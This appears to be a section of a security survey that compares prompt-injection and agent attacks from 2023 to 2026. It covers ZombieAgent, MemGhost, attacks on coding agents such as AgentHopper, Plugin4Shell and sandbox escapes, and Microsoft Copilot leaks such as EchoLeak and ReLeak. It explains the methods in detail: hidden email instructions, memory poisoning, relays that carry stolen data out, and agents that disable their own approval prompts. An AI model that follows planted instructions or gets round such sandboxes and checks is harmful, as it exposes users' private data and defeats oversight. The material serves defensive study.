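In December 2025 OpenAI made connectors, which link ChatGPT to outside services such as email and cloud storage, generally available. The security firm Radware found that attackers could exploit them. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* describes an email with instructions hidden in white text on a white background or in zero-size type. When the user asks ChatGPT to go through their email, the model can follow these instructions and send private data to an outside server before the user has seen the message. Radware also showed a version that starts from an uploaded file, one that plants instructions in ChatGPT's memory, and one that spreads through the inbox. OpenAI fixed the problem on 16 December but did not say how.

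This table compares ZombieAgent with both halves of the 2023 work, using the seven stages of Brodt and colleagues. Their analysis does not include the middle column.

| Stage | Bing Chat, 2023 | Mock applications, 2023 | ZombieAgent, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Web page in an open tab | Web page or email | Email or uploaded file |
| Privilege escalation | Page text overrides Bing Chat's instructions | Injected text overrides the developer's instructions | Injected text gets past ChatGPT's controls |
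| Reconnaissance | None | None | None |
| Persistence | None beyond the conversation | Stored notes | ChatGPT's memory |
| Command and control | None | Orders from a mock server | None |
| Lateral movement | None | Email to the user's contacts | Spread through the inbox |
| Action on objective | The user's name, if he reveals it and clicks | Email that spreads, pirate talk | Private data sent to a server |

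The live attack on the Bing Chat sidebar had three stages, and the one on ChatGPT had five. The two extra stages depend on a memory that lasts between sessions and a connection to the user's mailbox, which ChatGPT had in December 2025 but the Bing Chat sidebar lacked in early 2023.

The count of five stages may also be slightly too high. TechRadar lists persistence and spreading as separate ways to abuse the flaw, and it isn't clear that any single run went through all five. If stages from several variants can be counted together, the mock applications reach six.

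The change that matters most to victims is that an attack can now succeed without them doing anything unusual, which the stage count doesn't show. The journalist in the Bing Chat test had to confide in the assistant and then click a strange link, while ZombieAgent's victim only has to ask for help with his email.

### From the Gemini calendar flaw to Manus, 2026

In January 2026 The Hacker News reported that the firm Miggo Security had found another attack through a Google Calendar invitation. This time the instructions were in the invitation's description. When the user asked Gemini a question such as whether he had meetings on Tuesday, Gemini summarised his private meetings for the day, wrote the summary into a new calendar event, and gave him a harmless answer. In many company calendars the attacker could read the new event. Google has fixed this flaw too.

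The fixes of 2025 included stricter checks on web addresses, but here the data never went to an outside address. It stayed inside Google Calendar, in an event that the wrong person could see. The mail assistant Superhuman had a similar weakness. It loaded images only from approved sites, but one of these was Google's document site, which also hosts Google Forms. Willison explains in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* that an email with injected instructions could therefore submit the contents of dozens of other messages to the attacker's form. Superhuman issued a fix. EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft's Copilot, also extracted data without a click from the user.

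Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, argued that four pieces of research from ten days in July 2026 all reflected one flaw. The four don't fit together that well, because one concerned poisoned model weights, which an attacker changes before anyone types or retrieves anything, and another was a survey of connectors.

The third case is an ordinary software bug. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, starts one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks on Anthropic's site. Browsers mark simulated clicks as untrusted, but the assistant didn't check the mark, so another browser extension could fake a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, calendar or latest Google document. Anthropic wrote the tasks, and the attacker can't add to them. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the victim must already have installed a rogue extension with access to Anthropic's site, and that by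 default Claude still asks for approval before it acts.

TechRadar gives the bug's severity as 7.7 out of 10 under default settings and 9.6 if the user has let Claude act without asking. In May, after an earlier flaw, Anthropic had limited outside extensions to the nine tasks, but Manifold Security found on 7 July that the fake click still worked in the current version.

The fourth case, MemGhost, is a real prompt injection and has been measured better than most. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) describes how researchers trained a model to write emails that plant a false "fact" in an assistant's memory. They trained it offline against a copy of a personal agent, rewarding emails that got the agent to save the false fact without mentioning it in its reply. In one test case, the planted fact was that the user's daily Zelle payment limit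 had risen to $10,000.

The researchers used 56 new test cases and counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the memory, didn't mention it to the user, and acted on it in a later session. With the agent working in the background, the attack succeeded in 87.5% of runs against OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% against an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rates were generally lower when the user could see the agent's replies. All the tests began with the email already in the inbox, so the rates don't account for spam filtering.

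Also in July, Ayush Paul stole personal data from an assistant's memory. Claude keeps a summary of the user's past conversations, loads it into every new one, and can search the full history. In *The Memory Heist*, Paul (2026) got Claude to leak his name, employer and home town through its web browsing. A chatbot with memory switched on holds private data even if the user has connected nothing to it, and browsing supplies the other two parts of the lethal trifecta.

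In August, the security firm Zenity showed that approval prompts aren't a reliable defence. It sent one prepared email to a user of Claude in Chrome, who then asked Claude to summarise his inbox. Notebookcheck reports that the attack copied his Gmail contents, shared his whole Google Drive with the attacker, and took over his Slack, X and Claude accounts. It worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting.

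The latest case, reported in October 2026, involves Manus, an agent that can run code. Salt Labs, a security research group, sent instructions to a Gmail account connected to it. Manus recognised the first attempts as malicious and warned the owner. The researchers tried several encodings and finally used an obscure way of writing JavaScript with only a handful of different characters. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, Manus ran this code, apparently while trying to decode the text for display, and warned the owner only afterwards. The code was a harmless test statement, so the test doesn't show what a hostile program could have reached. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, and the attack no longer works.

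### Skill or new features?

Judging by the dates, new product features seem to explain most of the added stages. ChatGPT's memory reached most users in September 2024, and SpAIware appeared the same month. Connectors left beta in December 2025, and OpenAI was patching ZombieAgent by December 16. In each case, researchers had known the basic idea since 2023 but needed a product to test it on.

SpAIware comes closest to a clean test of the effect of adding persistence, because the macOS app already had the image leak. Attackers could use memory to make the attack persistent with almost no change to the technique for getting data out.

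Some later attacks took more skill than the first injections against GPT-3, which just told the model to do something else. MemGhost needed a specially trained model to write its emails, and blunt requests to quietly save something mostly failed. The calendar attack had to get around a design that kept the agents apart, and Salt Labs tried several encodings before one worked on Manus. In all three, the extra effort went into getting past a defence and added no new stage. Counting stages therefore mostly measures what products can do and misses much of the attackers' skill.

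The models also do work that attackers once had to do. Greshake and colleagues, for example, never told Bing Chat how to question a journalist. A more capable model needs even less guidance, so attacks look more sophisticated while requiring less of the attacker.

The number of people exposed has since grown. TechRadar quotes a 2026 survey by the security firm Menlo in which 36% of consumers had given an agent access to their email and 27% to their calendar. Few people could have been exposed in this way when Greshake and colleagues built their email client, because no such product existed yet.

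### What a demonstration can show

A good demonstration proves that an attack worked at least once, on a particular version of a product with particular settings. If the vendor then changes the product, as Google and OpenAI did, the change is decent independent evidence that the flaw was real. Demonstrations also reveal details that theory could not have predicted, such as the fact that Superhuman trusted a site that also hosts forms.

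The press accounts of ZombieAgent and the Gemini calendar flaw give no success rate. Because these systems behave differently from one run to the next, a video of one success doesn't show how many attempts it took. Failed attempts are rarely published, and Salt Labs' earlier ones are known only because they made the story more interesting.

Demonstrations also can't show that criminals use the method, or that nobody used it before the researchers did. Nassi and colleagues, for example, attacked only their own accounts. Fixes are also hard to judge from outside. OpenAI didn't explain its fix for ZombieAgent, so other researchers can't tell whether it removed the cause or just blocked Radware's version of the attack.

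The people publishing these attacks also have interests that affect which ones they look for. Radware sells security products, and a name like ZombieAgent is good advertising. Academics have reasons to impress too. Nassi and colleagues write that they hope their paper will be a "wake-up call" for the industry, and Nassi co-wrote both Morris II and the kill-chain paper that scores it. These interests don't make the attacks less real. But a researcher who wants attention will target newly launched features, so those features would collect new attacks quickly even if older parts of the product were just as weak.

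## Case reports: coding agents and the software around them

The assistants in the previous section could leak or change whatever their users had connected to them. Coding agents can do more damage because their work includes running programs. When a programmer asks one to fix a bug, it reads and edits the project's files, runs the tests, and uses the results to decide what to try next.

### From text to running code

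Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) write in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* that a coding agent routinely reads project descriptions, bug reports, code comments, logs, web pages and other people's libraries. Strangers can write most of this material. The machine the agent runs on often holds the programmer's SSH keys (which log in to other computers) and cloud credentials, and has permission to publish packages that other people install.

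If text in a bug report gets the agent to run a command, the command runs with the programmer's permissions. Researchers call this remote code execution because an attacker elsewhere chooses what runs on the machine. Brodt and colleagues list remote code execution as an outcome of prompt injection only for applications that can use a command line.

Code execution also makes the attacker less dependent on the model. To steal mail through ChatGPT, the attacker needs the model to keep following instructions while it searches, copies and sends. A coding agent only has to start an ordinary malicious program once. The model's later refusals don't affect that program.

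To try to prevent this, vendors may make the agent ask before it edits a file or runs a command, unless the command is on a list of harmless ones. They may also confine the agent to the project's folder with a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach.

The attacks in this section got past these barriers in one of three ways. In some, planted text deceived the model. In others, the attacker exploited an ordinary software bug without involving the model. The rest chained the two, with planted text getting the model to do something that, because of a software flaw, caused code to run.

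These cases can be sorted by what would have stopped the attack. The problem was the model if the attack would have failed only against a model that ignored all planted instructions. It was a software bug if the attack would have failed only if the software around the model had enforced its intended limits. If either would have been enough, the attack was a chain.

### Agents that changed their own settings

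In 2025 Johann Rehberger noticed that GitHub Copilot could write files in the open project without asking. One of those files holds the editor's settings, including one that turns off all of Copilot's requests for approval. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes how text in a source file or on a web page can get Copilot to change that setting and then run the attacker's command without asking. In the demonstration, the command opened the calculator, a traditional harmless way to prove that an attacker could have run a harmful command instead.

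Rehberger also hid the instructions in invisible characters. This worked several times, but he found it unreliable, and models often refused.

He reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, was already tracking it and fixed it in August under the identifier CVE-2025-53773. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had no record of anyone exploiting it at that time. The fix may have been incomplete. In a November 2025 social-media post collected in Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773*, a researcher says that he got around the fix and that Microsoft had released another under CVE-2025-64660.

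Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a similar flaw that summer. Abu (2025), in *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells*, describes an attack that the security group Aim Labs named CurXecute. Cursor kept a file listing the MCP servers it should start, and it started any new entry immediately. In Abu's example, an attacker posts a message in a public Slack channel. Cursor's agent fetches the message through MCP and follows its instructions to add an entry to the file. Cursor then runs the command in that entry. Abu says the command ran even if the user rejected the edit, because Cursor had already saved it to disk.

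The public record of the flaw, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, describes the gap differently. Cursor required approval to change an existing file of this type, but not to create one. Aim Labs reported the problem on 7 July 2025, and Cursor merged a patch the next day. Abu says version 1.3 contains the fix, but the record lists 1.3.9, which makes it harder for users to find out whether they are safe.

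The record also contains two conflicting severity scores out of 10. The score submitted with the advisory is 8.6, based on the attack being complex, while NIST considered the attack simple and gave the flaw 9.8. Part of the disagreement may be about how to count the injection. Cursor's advisory, which SecurityWeek quotes, says the flaw is dangerous "if chained with a separate prompt injection vulnerability", which suggests that the attacker must first find a second flaw. But if most models will eventually follow some planted text, the attacker can largely assume that the second flaw exists.

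For a few weeks in 2025, several coding agents had flaws like these at once, and Rehberger wondered whether one piece of text could exploit them all. Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper* describes a text that worked against Copilot, Amp, Amazon Q and Kiro. The text contains conditional instructions, so each agent follows the part meant for it. The attack changes the agent's configuration in Copilot, Amp and Kiro, while in Amazon Q it uses a file-search command that can also start other programs.

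The agent then downloads and runs an ordinary program, which looks for other repositories (projects with a stored history of changes) on the machine, inserts the planted text into them, and uploads the changes to GitHub. The cycle repeats when another programmer downloads the infected code and an agent reads it. Because the program does the copying, AgentHopper needs the model only to start it on each new machine, whereas the email worm Morris II relied on a model to write every copy of its message.

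Rehberger's program prompted him for approval before changing each repository, and he published it only after the vendors had fixed the flaws. Two of the defences he recommends predate coding agents: a passphrase on the keys that authorise uploads, and a rule that blocks unreviewed changes to a project's main branch. Both can stop the program from spreading even if the model has already followed the planted text.

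Other researchers combined flaws in the same way. *Takedown* (2025) reports arbitrary command execution in five coding agents and data theft in four, without user approval.

### Files that other programs trust

A sandbox should limit the damage when an agent follows planted text. In July 2026, Cohen and colleagues at Pillar Security published seven ways around the sandboxes and other restrictions of four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent stayed inside the sandbox and wrote a file it was allowed to write, and a program outside the sandbox later ran the file or followed the settings in it.

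One of the Cursor attacks used the Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code. Python projects often keep their own copy of the interpreter in the project folder, where the agent could modify it. Cursor's Python extension, which wasn't in the sandbox, then ran the modified copy while checking which versions of Python were available.

Some other attacks exploited gaps in the agents' restrictions. Antigravity's macOS sandbox allowed everything except a list of forbidden operations, and the list was incomplete. Codex ran a git command without approval because the command's name suggested that it only displayed information, but certain options let it do more. Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could all reach Docker, a privileged background service, and use it to do things they weren't allowed to do directly.

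Cohen and colleagues list five of the seven problems as fixed. Google accepted the two Antigravity reports as valid but downgraded them because it considered the flaws difficult to exploit. For one, it noted that the user would have to trust a malicious repository or fall for some other trick. This is not very reassuring, since programmers download and open strangers' repositories all the time.

Most of these attacks take more than one step, because planted text first has to get the agent to write the file. At least one may work without the model, since Cursor ran commands listed in a project's configuration file, and a malicious repository could presumably already contain that file.

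### Plug-ins that changed after review

Plug-ins give a coding agent new commands, instructions and connections. In the setup Red Hat (2026) describes, they run outside any sandbox with all of the user's permissions. The user approves the installation but not each script the plug-in later calls. There is also no check on updates, so anyone who reinstalls a plug-in gets whatever its developer uploaded last.

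More careful marketplaces pin their plug-ins. Git, which most programmers use to track changes, identifies each saved snapshot of a project by a 40-character code called a hash. The marketplace records the hash of the snapshot it reviewed, and the agent should then install exactly that snapshot.

In September 2026, the firm Air Security published Plugin4Shell, a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. All four requested a plug-in's pinned snapshot but never checked that they had received it. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains that a git branch, which is a separate line of work, can have a name that looks exactly like a snapshot's hash. Someone who controls the plug-in's repository can use this ambiguity to deliver different code, and the agent will still report that it installed the pinned snapshot. Gemini CLI had a different ambiguity with the same result.

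The attacker needs control of the plug-in's repository, either by writing the plug-in or by taking over someone else's, but doesn't need to deceive a model. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) adds that Claude Code and Codex update plug-ins in the background by default. When the marketplace moves the pin to a newer version, the malicious code can reach people who installed the plug-in long ago, without any action on their part.

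The fix is one line of code that compares the installed snapshot with the pin and stops if they differ. Anthropic and OpenAI have patched their agents. As of September, Microsoft had not patched Copilot, and Google won't patch Gemini CLI, which it is retiring. Google advises users to move to Antigravity, which doesn't use this pinning system but was one of the tools Cohen and colleagues bypassed in July.

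According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub replied that its own site blocks branch names that imitate hashes. The researchers pointed out that Copilot also accepts plug-ins from other hosts, including Bitbucket, which allows such names.

Air calls this the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, but that's debatable given MCPoison, a 2025 flaw described by Tenable. Cursor linked the user's approval of an MCP server to the server's name instead of its contents, so an attacker could wait for the user to approve a harmless server and then change the command behind it. Air also has a commercial interest, since it runs a plug-in marketplace that it says was not affected.

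### ConfigPoisoning

GitLab (2026) published details of another ordinary bug on 2 October, this one in DeepSeek-Reasonix Studio, a desktop program for developers who work with coding agents. When git compares two versions of a file, it can run a helper program to convert them first, and a repository's configuration can name that helper. If a Reasonix user opened a malicious repository and looked at what had changed in a file, git could run the attacker's program.

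The developers of Reasonix knew about the gap. Their code already blocked four similar features, and they had noted in a comment the one they left open. They couldn't just add it to the list of blocked settings, because the repository's author chooses the helper's name. GitLab opened a private report on 27 August 2026. The developers accepted it on 29 September and released a fix the next day. The flaw was assigned CVE-2026-102437.

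Cloning a repository doesn't copy the configuration file that the attack needs, so an attacker would have to deliver it another way, such as in an archive or a synced folder. But GitLab points out that a coding agent that has followed planted text could write the file into a clean repository. The bug would then be one step in a multi-step attack. GitLab says it has found this type of flaw in several other widely used coding agents and will publish the details once fixes are available.

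### When the software has no bug to fix

In July 2026, Khlaaf and Milanov of the AI Now Institute published an attack that needed no plug-in or configuration file. Their *Exploit Brief* describes how Claude Code and Codex ran hostile code after a user asked them to check a software library for security problems. The attacker had spread instructions across the library's source code.

Both agents were in a mode that runs a command without asking for approval when an automatic check classifies it as safe. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* explains that the planted text presented a malicious program as a routine part of the project's checks, and the agent accepted this. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

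This attack has no simple fix because the automatic check has to judge what a program is for, and the attacker writes much of the evidence it uses. Blocking all programs that come with a library would stop the attack but also keep the agent from running the library's tests, which a reviewer may have good reason to run.

GitHub had the same difficulty with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. The Stack reports that GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin found it the most resistant to his test attacks but could still trick it reliably. He concluded that people still need to monitor what the model does, although better models may eventually need fewer confirmations. The automatic modes in the AI Now attack had already removed many of those confirmations.

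### Different flaws need different repairs

The table sorts the cases by the two questions from the start of the section. The repairs would stop each attack as its finders described it.

| Case | Group | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now's library review | Deceived model | No complete repair; limit what the agent can reach |
| Plugin4Shell | Software bug | Compare the installed code with the pin |
| MCPoison | Software bug | Ask again if an approved server's contents change |
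| ConfigPoisoning through an archive | Software bug | Stop git from running helpers that the repository names |
| ConfigPoisoning through an agent | Chain | The same, or keep the agent from writing git's configuration |
| Copilot and CurXecute | Chain | Ask before the agent changes settings that can run code |
| AgentHopper | Chain | Fix the flaw in each of the four agents |
| Most of the July sandbox findings | Chain | Protect trusted files, or restrict the programs that use them |

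Vendors can patch the software bugs in the usual way, and testers can check the patches. For example, once an agent checks a plug-in against its pin, an attacker can't bypass the check by rewording the attack. As with other software, some vendors are slow to release patches, some products are no longer supported, and some users don't update.

Blocking either part of a chain stops the attack, so a vendor can repair either the model or the software. In these cases vendors mostly repaired the software, because nobody knows how to make a model ignore all planted instructions. But the attacker can then look for another file to write. When Microsoft asked Rehberger for more information about the Copilot flaw, he found that Copilot could also write a file of automatic tasks and add fake MCP servers. Programmers often use several agents in the same project folder, so one agent might also be able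 to change another's settings.

This is why Cohen and colleagues recommend forbidding everything by default and allowing only what the agent needs. They also recommend running the agent's helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent. Both changes are conventional software engineering, but they take much more work than adding one file to a list.

The best available protection against a deceived model is to limit what the agent can reach. Someone who wants an agent to review a stranger's library can run the agent on a temporary machine with no credentials and no connection to the company's network. The agent may still run a hostile program, but there will be little for the program to steal.

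### Is this just conventional application security?

There is good evidence for the view that many "AI vulnerabilities" are well-known software flaws in products that happen to contain a model. Rehberger describes agents' ability to change their own configuration as a common design flaw, one that developers should catch early by thinking through how someone might attack the product. Debian's *CVE-2025-53773* gives the official description of his Copilot attack as "command injection", a type of flaw that long predates language models. The record for CurXecute also uses two general categories of software weakness, neither specific to AI.

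*BadVibes* (2026), a Black Hat conference presentation, lists command-injection flaws that researchers reported in coding agents, including four in Claude Code, four in Kiro and three in Cursor. The list gives CVEs for only two of these eleven. In one case, Gemini CLI was designed to identify all the commands in a line before running it, but its check missed code in a form that isn't classified as a command in PowerShell, the Windows command language.

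Plugin4Shell fits this view completely, because a model that never followed planted instructions would still install the malicious plug-in. Brodt and colleagues explicitly exclude traditional software exploits from promptware, so an attack like this can run code on a programmer's machine without passing through any stage of their kill chain.

The chains fit less well. An editor that runs whatever a settings file lists isn't very dangerous if only the programmer can write that file. It becomes dangerous when the editor gets an agent that can write the file and also reads messages from strangers. The repair has to be made in the software, but adding the model made it necessary. Cohen and colleagues argue on these grounds that agents need their own threat model, meaning an account of who might attack a system and how. Their employer sells a product for this, but the argument doesn't depend on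 the product.

Abu goes further and calls the pattern "intrinsic", because a model's output determines what an agent does next. Rehberger seems to agree, though he thinks developers should have caught many of the individual flaws. According to *39C3*, heise online's report on his talk at a hacker conference, vendors have fixed many of these flaws, but the fundamental problem remains.

AI Now's attack is the hardest case for the conventional view, because ordinary security measures can limit the damage but can't help the agent determine whether a stranger's program is a real test or an attack. This is only one case, and published demonstrations can't show how common such attacks are. CVE records won't show this either, because they describe faulty versions of software, which suits a missing hash check much better than a model's mistaken judgement.

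## One product line over time: Microsoft's Copilot assistants, 2024 to 2026

Microsoft has patched its Copilot assistants many times since 2024, and outside researchers have kept attacking the patched versions. Unlike a single demonstration, their reports show what happened after each fix.

Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* counts more than 80 products called Copilot, two of which are relevant here. Microsoft 365 Copilot is for organisations and can search an employee's email, files and Teams chats. The consumer Copilot is for individuals, who can connect it to accounts such as Gmail. A fix to one is little evidence that the other has been fixed.

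A fix for data theft can block a route by which data leaves, or it can address the underlying cause by stopping the model from following instructions in text written by a stranger. Blocking a route stops every attack that depends on it, however the attacker words the instructions, but an attacker who finds another route can still steal data. Removing the cause would stop all these attacks, but no one knows how to do it.

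### The hidden-character email, 2024

In August 2024 Johann Rehberger, who also found the SpAIware flaw in ChatGPT, published an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Instructions in an email got Copilot to search the user's other mail and write what it found into a link. Copilot wrote this text in Unicode characters that screens don't display, so the link looked ordinary. If the user clicked the link, the hidden text went to the attacker's server.

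Rehberger reported the problem in January 2024, and Microsoft fixed it before he published, though he couldn't tell exactly what it had changed. A year after his report, Copilot was removing links to outside websites from its answers. This would have stopped his attack, but it didn't stop the next one.

### EchoLeak, 2025

In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, told Microsoft that an attacker could steal a company's data through Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending one email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is Aim Labs' account of the flaw, CVE-2025-32711.

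Copilot first had to retrieve the email into its context window. Many retrieval systems convert each passage of text into a point in a mathematical space and fetch the passages closest to the user's question. A short email occupies one point, so few questions would bring it up. Aim Labs didn't know how Copilot's search worked, but assumed it worked similarly. They sent a long email that repeated the instructions many times, each time under a heading for a guide to a different office topic, such as leave of absence. Copilot then retrieved the email for questions on various topics, even if the employee didn't mention it.

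The attack then had to get past four checks:

1. A classifier looked for injected instructions before they reached the model. Aim Labs worded the email as a request to the person receiving it and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let it through. The model read the request and put the most sensitive information in its context into a web address.
2. Copilot removed outside links from its answers. Markdown, the notation Copilot uses to format text, lets a writer put a link's address beside the link text or further down, like a footnote. The filter recognised only the first form. An image written the second way also survived, and a browser loads images without waiting for a click.
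3. The Copilot web page had a content security policy, a list of sites from which the browser may load images. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but Microsoft Teams was, and one Teams service would fetch any address that it received. The browser asked Teams for the image, and Teams passed the request to the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address.
4. Copilot normally names the sources of its answers. The email asked its reader not to refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out.

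An earlier version of Aim Labs' attack used SharePoint, Microsoft's service for company websites, instead of Teams. It worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, so Aim Labs kept looking for another method.

The link filter and the Teams service had ordinary software gaps, which a programmer can close. The classifier's task was harder, because a manager could plausibly send an employee a similar email. Ravia says that detecting such a message is inherently difficult, "though not completely unattainable". He calls the attack a "scope violation", which is a more specific name for the confused deputy problem. Text from outside the organisation made the model use data from inside it.

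According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, although both records describe an attack that needs no privileges and no user action.

### What changed after EchoLeak

Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, and the flaw became public on 11 June. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the history of the case from public sources and reports two kinds of change. Copilot now strips footnote-style links and embedded images from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options that keep Copilot from using outside communications in some situations.

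The first change blocks the particular way the attack wrote its address. Reddy and Gujral don't mention any change to the Teams service that relayed the data. Later attacks used other relays, as one would expect if Microsoft had closed this one, but that doesn't prove it did.

The second change keeps text from unknown senders away from private data, rather than blocking a route for data to leave or making the model harder to fool. Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak would fail by design if Copilot never used mail from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. But Copilot then also couldn't compare a new supplier's offer with the company's budget. They ran no experiments, and based their judgements about which defences would have worked on the published details.

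### Two more exits from Microsoft 365 Copilot

In October 2025 Rehberger reported another leak, through a feature that displayed web pages inside the chat. Copilot removed ordinary images from these pages. Rehberger asked Copilot to write a page that loaded outside material in as many ways as it could, and a background image specified in the page's style sheet worked. Images could still load only from a list of permitted sites, which differed from one Microsoft site to another. The rules for fonts were looser, so he had the page request a font from his server and included the stolen text in the font's address.

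The preview was closed by default, so the user should have had to open it, but a short request in the planted text got Copilot to open it. In one demonstration, the user opened a shared Word document and typed a greeting to Copilot, which then found one of his emails and leaked it.

Rehberger combined this exfiltration method with Microsoft 365 Copilot's new memory feature. A document contained an instruction that took effect when the user answered a harmless question at the end of Copilot's summary. Copilot then saved a memory with the instruction to display future passwords in a page with one of these fonts. From then on, any password the user pasted into a new conversation went to the attacker.

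Microsoft fixed the memory problem on 6 December 2025 and the font leak on 5 March 2026. The public record of the leak (GCVE, 2026) classifies it as command injection and describes it in one sentence, with no details of the fix.

SearchLeak followed in June 2026. The security firm Varonis found the flaw in the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Taler's *SearchLeak* (2026), it could expose data including emails and login codes. The victim had to click a link to a real Microsoft site, and the link put the attacker's request into Copilot. TechRadar reports that the data got past the content security policy through Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which made a request on the attacker's behalf. Microsoft patched the flaw that month.

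### ReLeak, 2026

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in 2025, and the team that found EchoLeak became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026 the team published ReLeak, a set of three more ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with an email. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the researchers used AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts.

All three attacks begin much as EchoLeak did. The email arrives, Copilot processes it during a normal request, and Microsoft's protections against injection fail to stop it. Punto Informatico explains that Copilot wouldn't carry out blatant commands, but the researchers could make their instructions look like legitimate requests. The model then gathers information that the employee is allowed to see. The attacks differ in how that information leaves:

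* **Bing.** Copilot puts the information into the address of an image in its answer. When the browser loads the image, Bing requests it from the attacker's server and passes on the data. This is EchoLeak's exit with Bing in place of Teams.
* **Documents.** Copilot creates a file that contains a link with the information in its address, and saves it to OneDrive or SharePoint. Microsoft's background software later visits the link, even if the chat has ended. The researchers reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files.
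* **Code.** Copilot runs Python code that sends the information straight to the attacker's server. Microsoft's documentation says that the sandbox for this code blocks outgoing traffic, but the researchers found a way around the block.

The Bing route is the most awkward for Microsoft. The list of permitted image sites that Ravia published in June 2025 already included Bing, so any reader could see that Bing was worth checking for the same weakness as Teams. SearchLeak used Bing as a relay in 2026, and ReLeak used it again after Microsoft patched SearchLeak. The two attacks may have used different Bing functions, so the earlier patch may have worked for the one it covered.

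Even a perfect content security policy on the chat page would not have closed the other two routes, because neither depends on what the browser may load. In one, background software visits the link in the document, and in the other, the code sends its own request.

Each route worked independently, but Cato didn't demonstrate all three in one attack. ReLeak is therefore better described as a single entry point with three separate exit routes, not as a longer attack chain than EchoLeak.

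Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026, but it isn't clear which flaw it reported on which date. Microsoft fixed the code route on 17 September, 28 to 50 days after the report. It took 83 to 105 days to fix the document route and 87 to 109 days to fix the Bing route. Only the code flaw had a full public CVE record when Infosecurity Magazine reported the findings.

### The consumer Copilot: Reprompt and CoSnitch

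Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on the consumer Copilot that used a link and needed no email. A link to Copilot's real website can contain a request for the assistant, just as a link to a search engine can contain a search. If a logged-in victim clicked the attacker's link, Copilot carried out the request as if the victim had typed it.

The request sent data out by having Copilot fetch a web page from the attacker's server, with personal information included in the page's address. Copilot had a safeguard that removed sensitive data from such addresses, but it applied only to the first attempt, so Varonis told Copilot to do everything twice. In a test with a made-up secret phrase, the safeguard removed the phrase on the first attempt but not on the second.

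The attacker's server could answer each visit with a new instruction, so the attacker could ask where the victim lived and choose the next question based on the answer. The attack continued even if the victim closed the tab. This gave the attacker command and control, one of the seven stages, for as long as the session lasted. Microsoft 365 Copilot was not affected.

TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) says that Microsoft patched Reprompt in January 2026. Varonis doesn't give the date of its report. uinat.pages.dev dates the report to August 2025, but it also dates the publication to February, after TechRepublic had covered it.

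Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a second attack of this type. By then, a Reprompt-style link only filled in the text box, and the user still had to press Enter. Varonis asked Copilot why a link couldn't send the request automatically. Over several exchanges, Copilot named an undocumented setting that had once allowed this and the protections that supposedly disabled it. The researchers added the setting to a link, and the link sent the request automatically.

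The attack then sent data out the same way Reprompt did, through a visit to the attacker's server with the data in the address. It could also reach the victim's connected accounts, and in one test Copilot retrieved an email that contained a password. A separate flaw let a web page plant instructions in Copilot's memory when the user asked for a summary. Varonis used a planted memory to make Copilot say that a known software vulnerability posed no risk. Blocking the routes for sending data out wouldn't stop this kind of attack, because it doesn't need to send any.

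Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* offers only speculation about what the patch did.

### The repair record

The table includes the attacks by Rehberger and Varonis between EchoLeak and ReLeak because, without them, Microsoft 365 Copilot would seem to have faced few attacks that year.

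| Flaw | Exit | Reported | Fixed | What the fix changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft 365 Copilot** | | | | |
| Hidden-character email | Link that the user clicks | January 2024 | By August 2024 | Unknown |
| EchoLeak | Image, relayed by Teams | January 2025 | May 2025 | Reportedly strips some links and images, and can limit use of outside mail; change to Teams unknown |
| Planted memories | None needed | October 2025 | 6 December 2025 | Probably training and input filters, in Rehberger's view |
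| Font leak | Font in a page preview | 16 October 2025 | 5 March 2026 | Unknown |
| SearchLeak | Bing | Unknown | June 2026 | Unknown |
| ReLeak, code | Direct from the code sandbox | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | Unknown |
| ReLeak, documents | Microsoft's background software | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | Unknown |
| ReLeak, Bing | Image, relayed by Bing | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | Unknown |
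| **Consumer Copilot** | | | | |
| Reprompt | Copilot's page fetching | August 2025, unconfirmed | January 2026 | Unknown |
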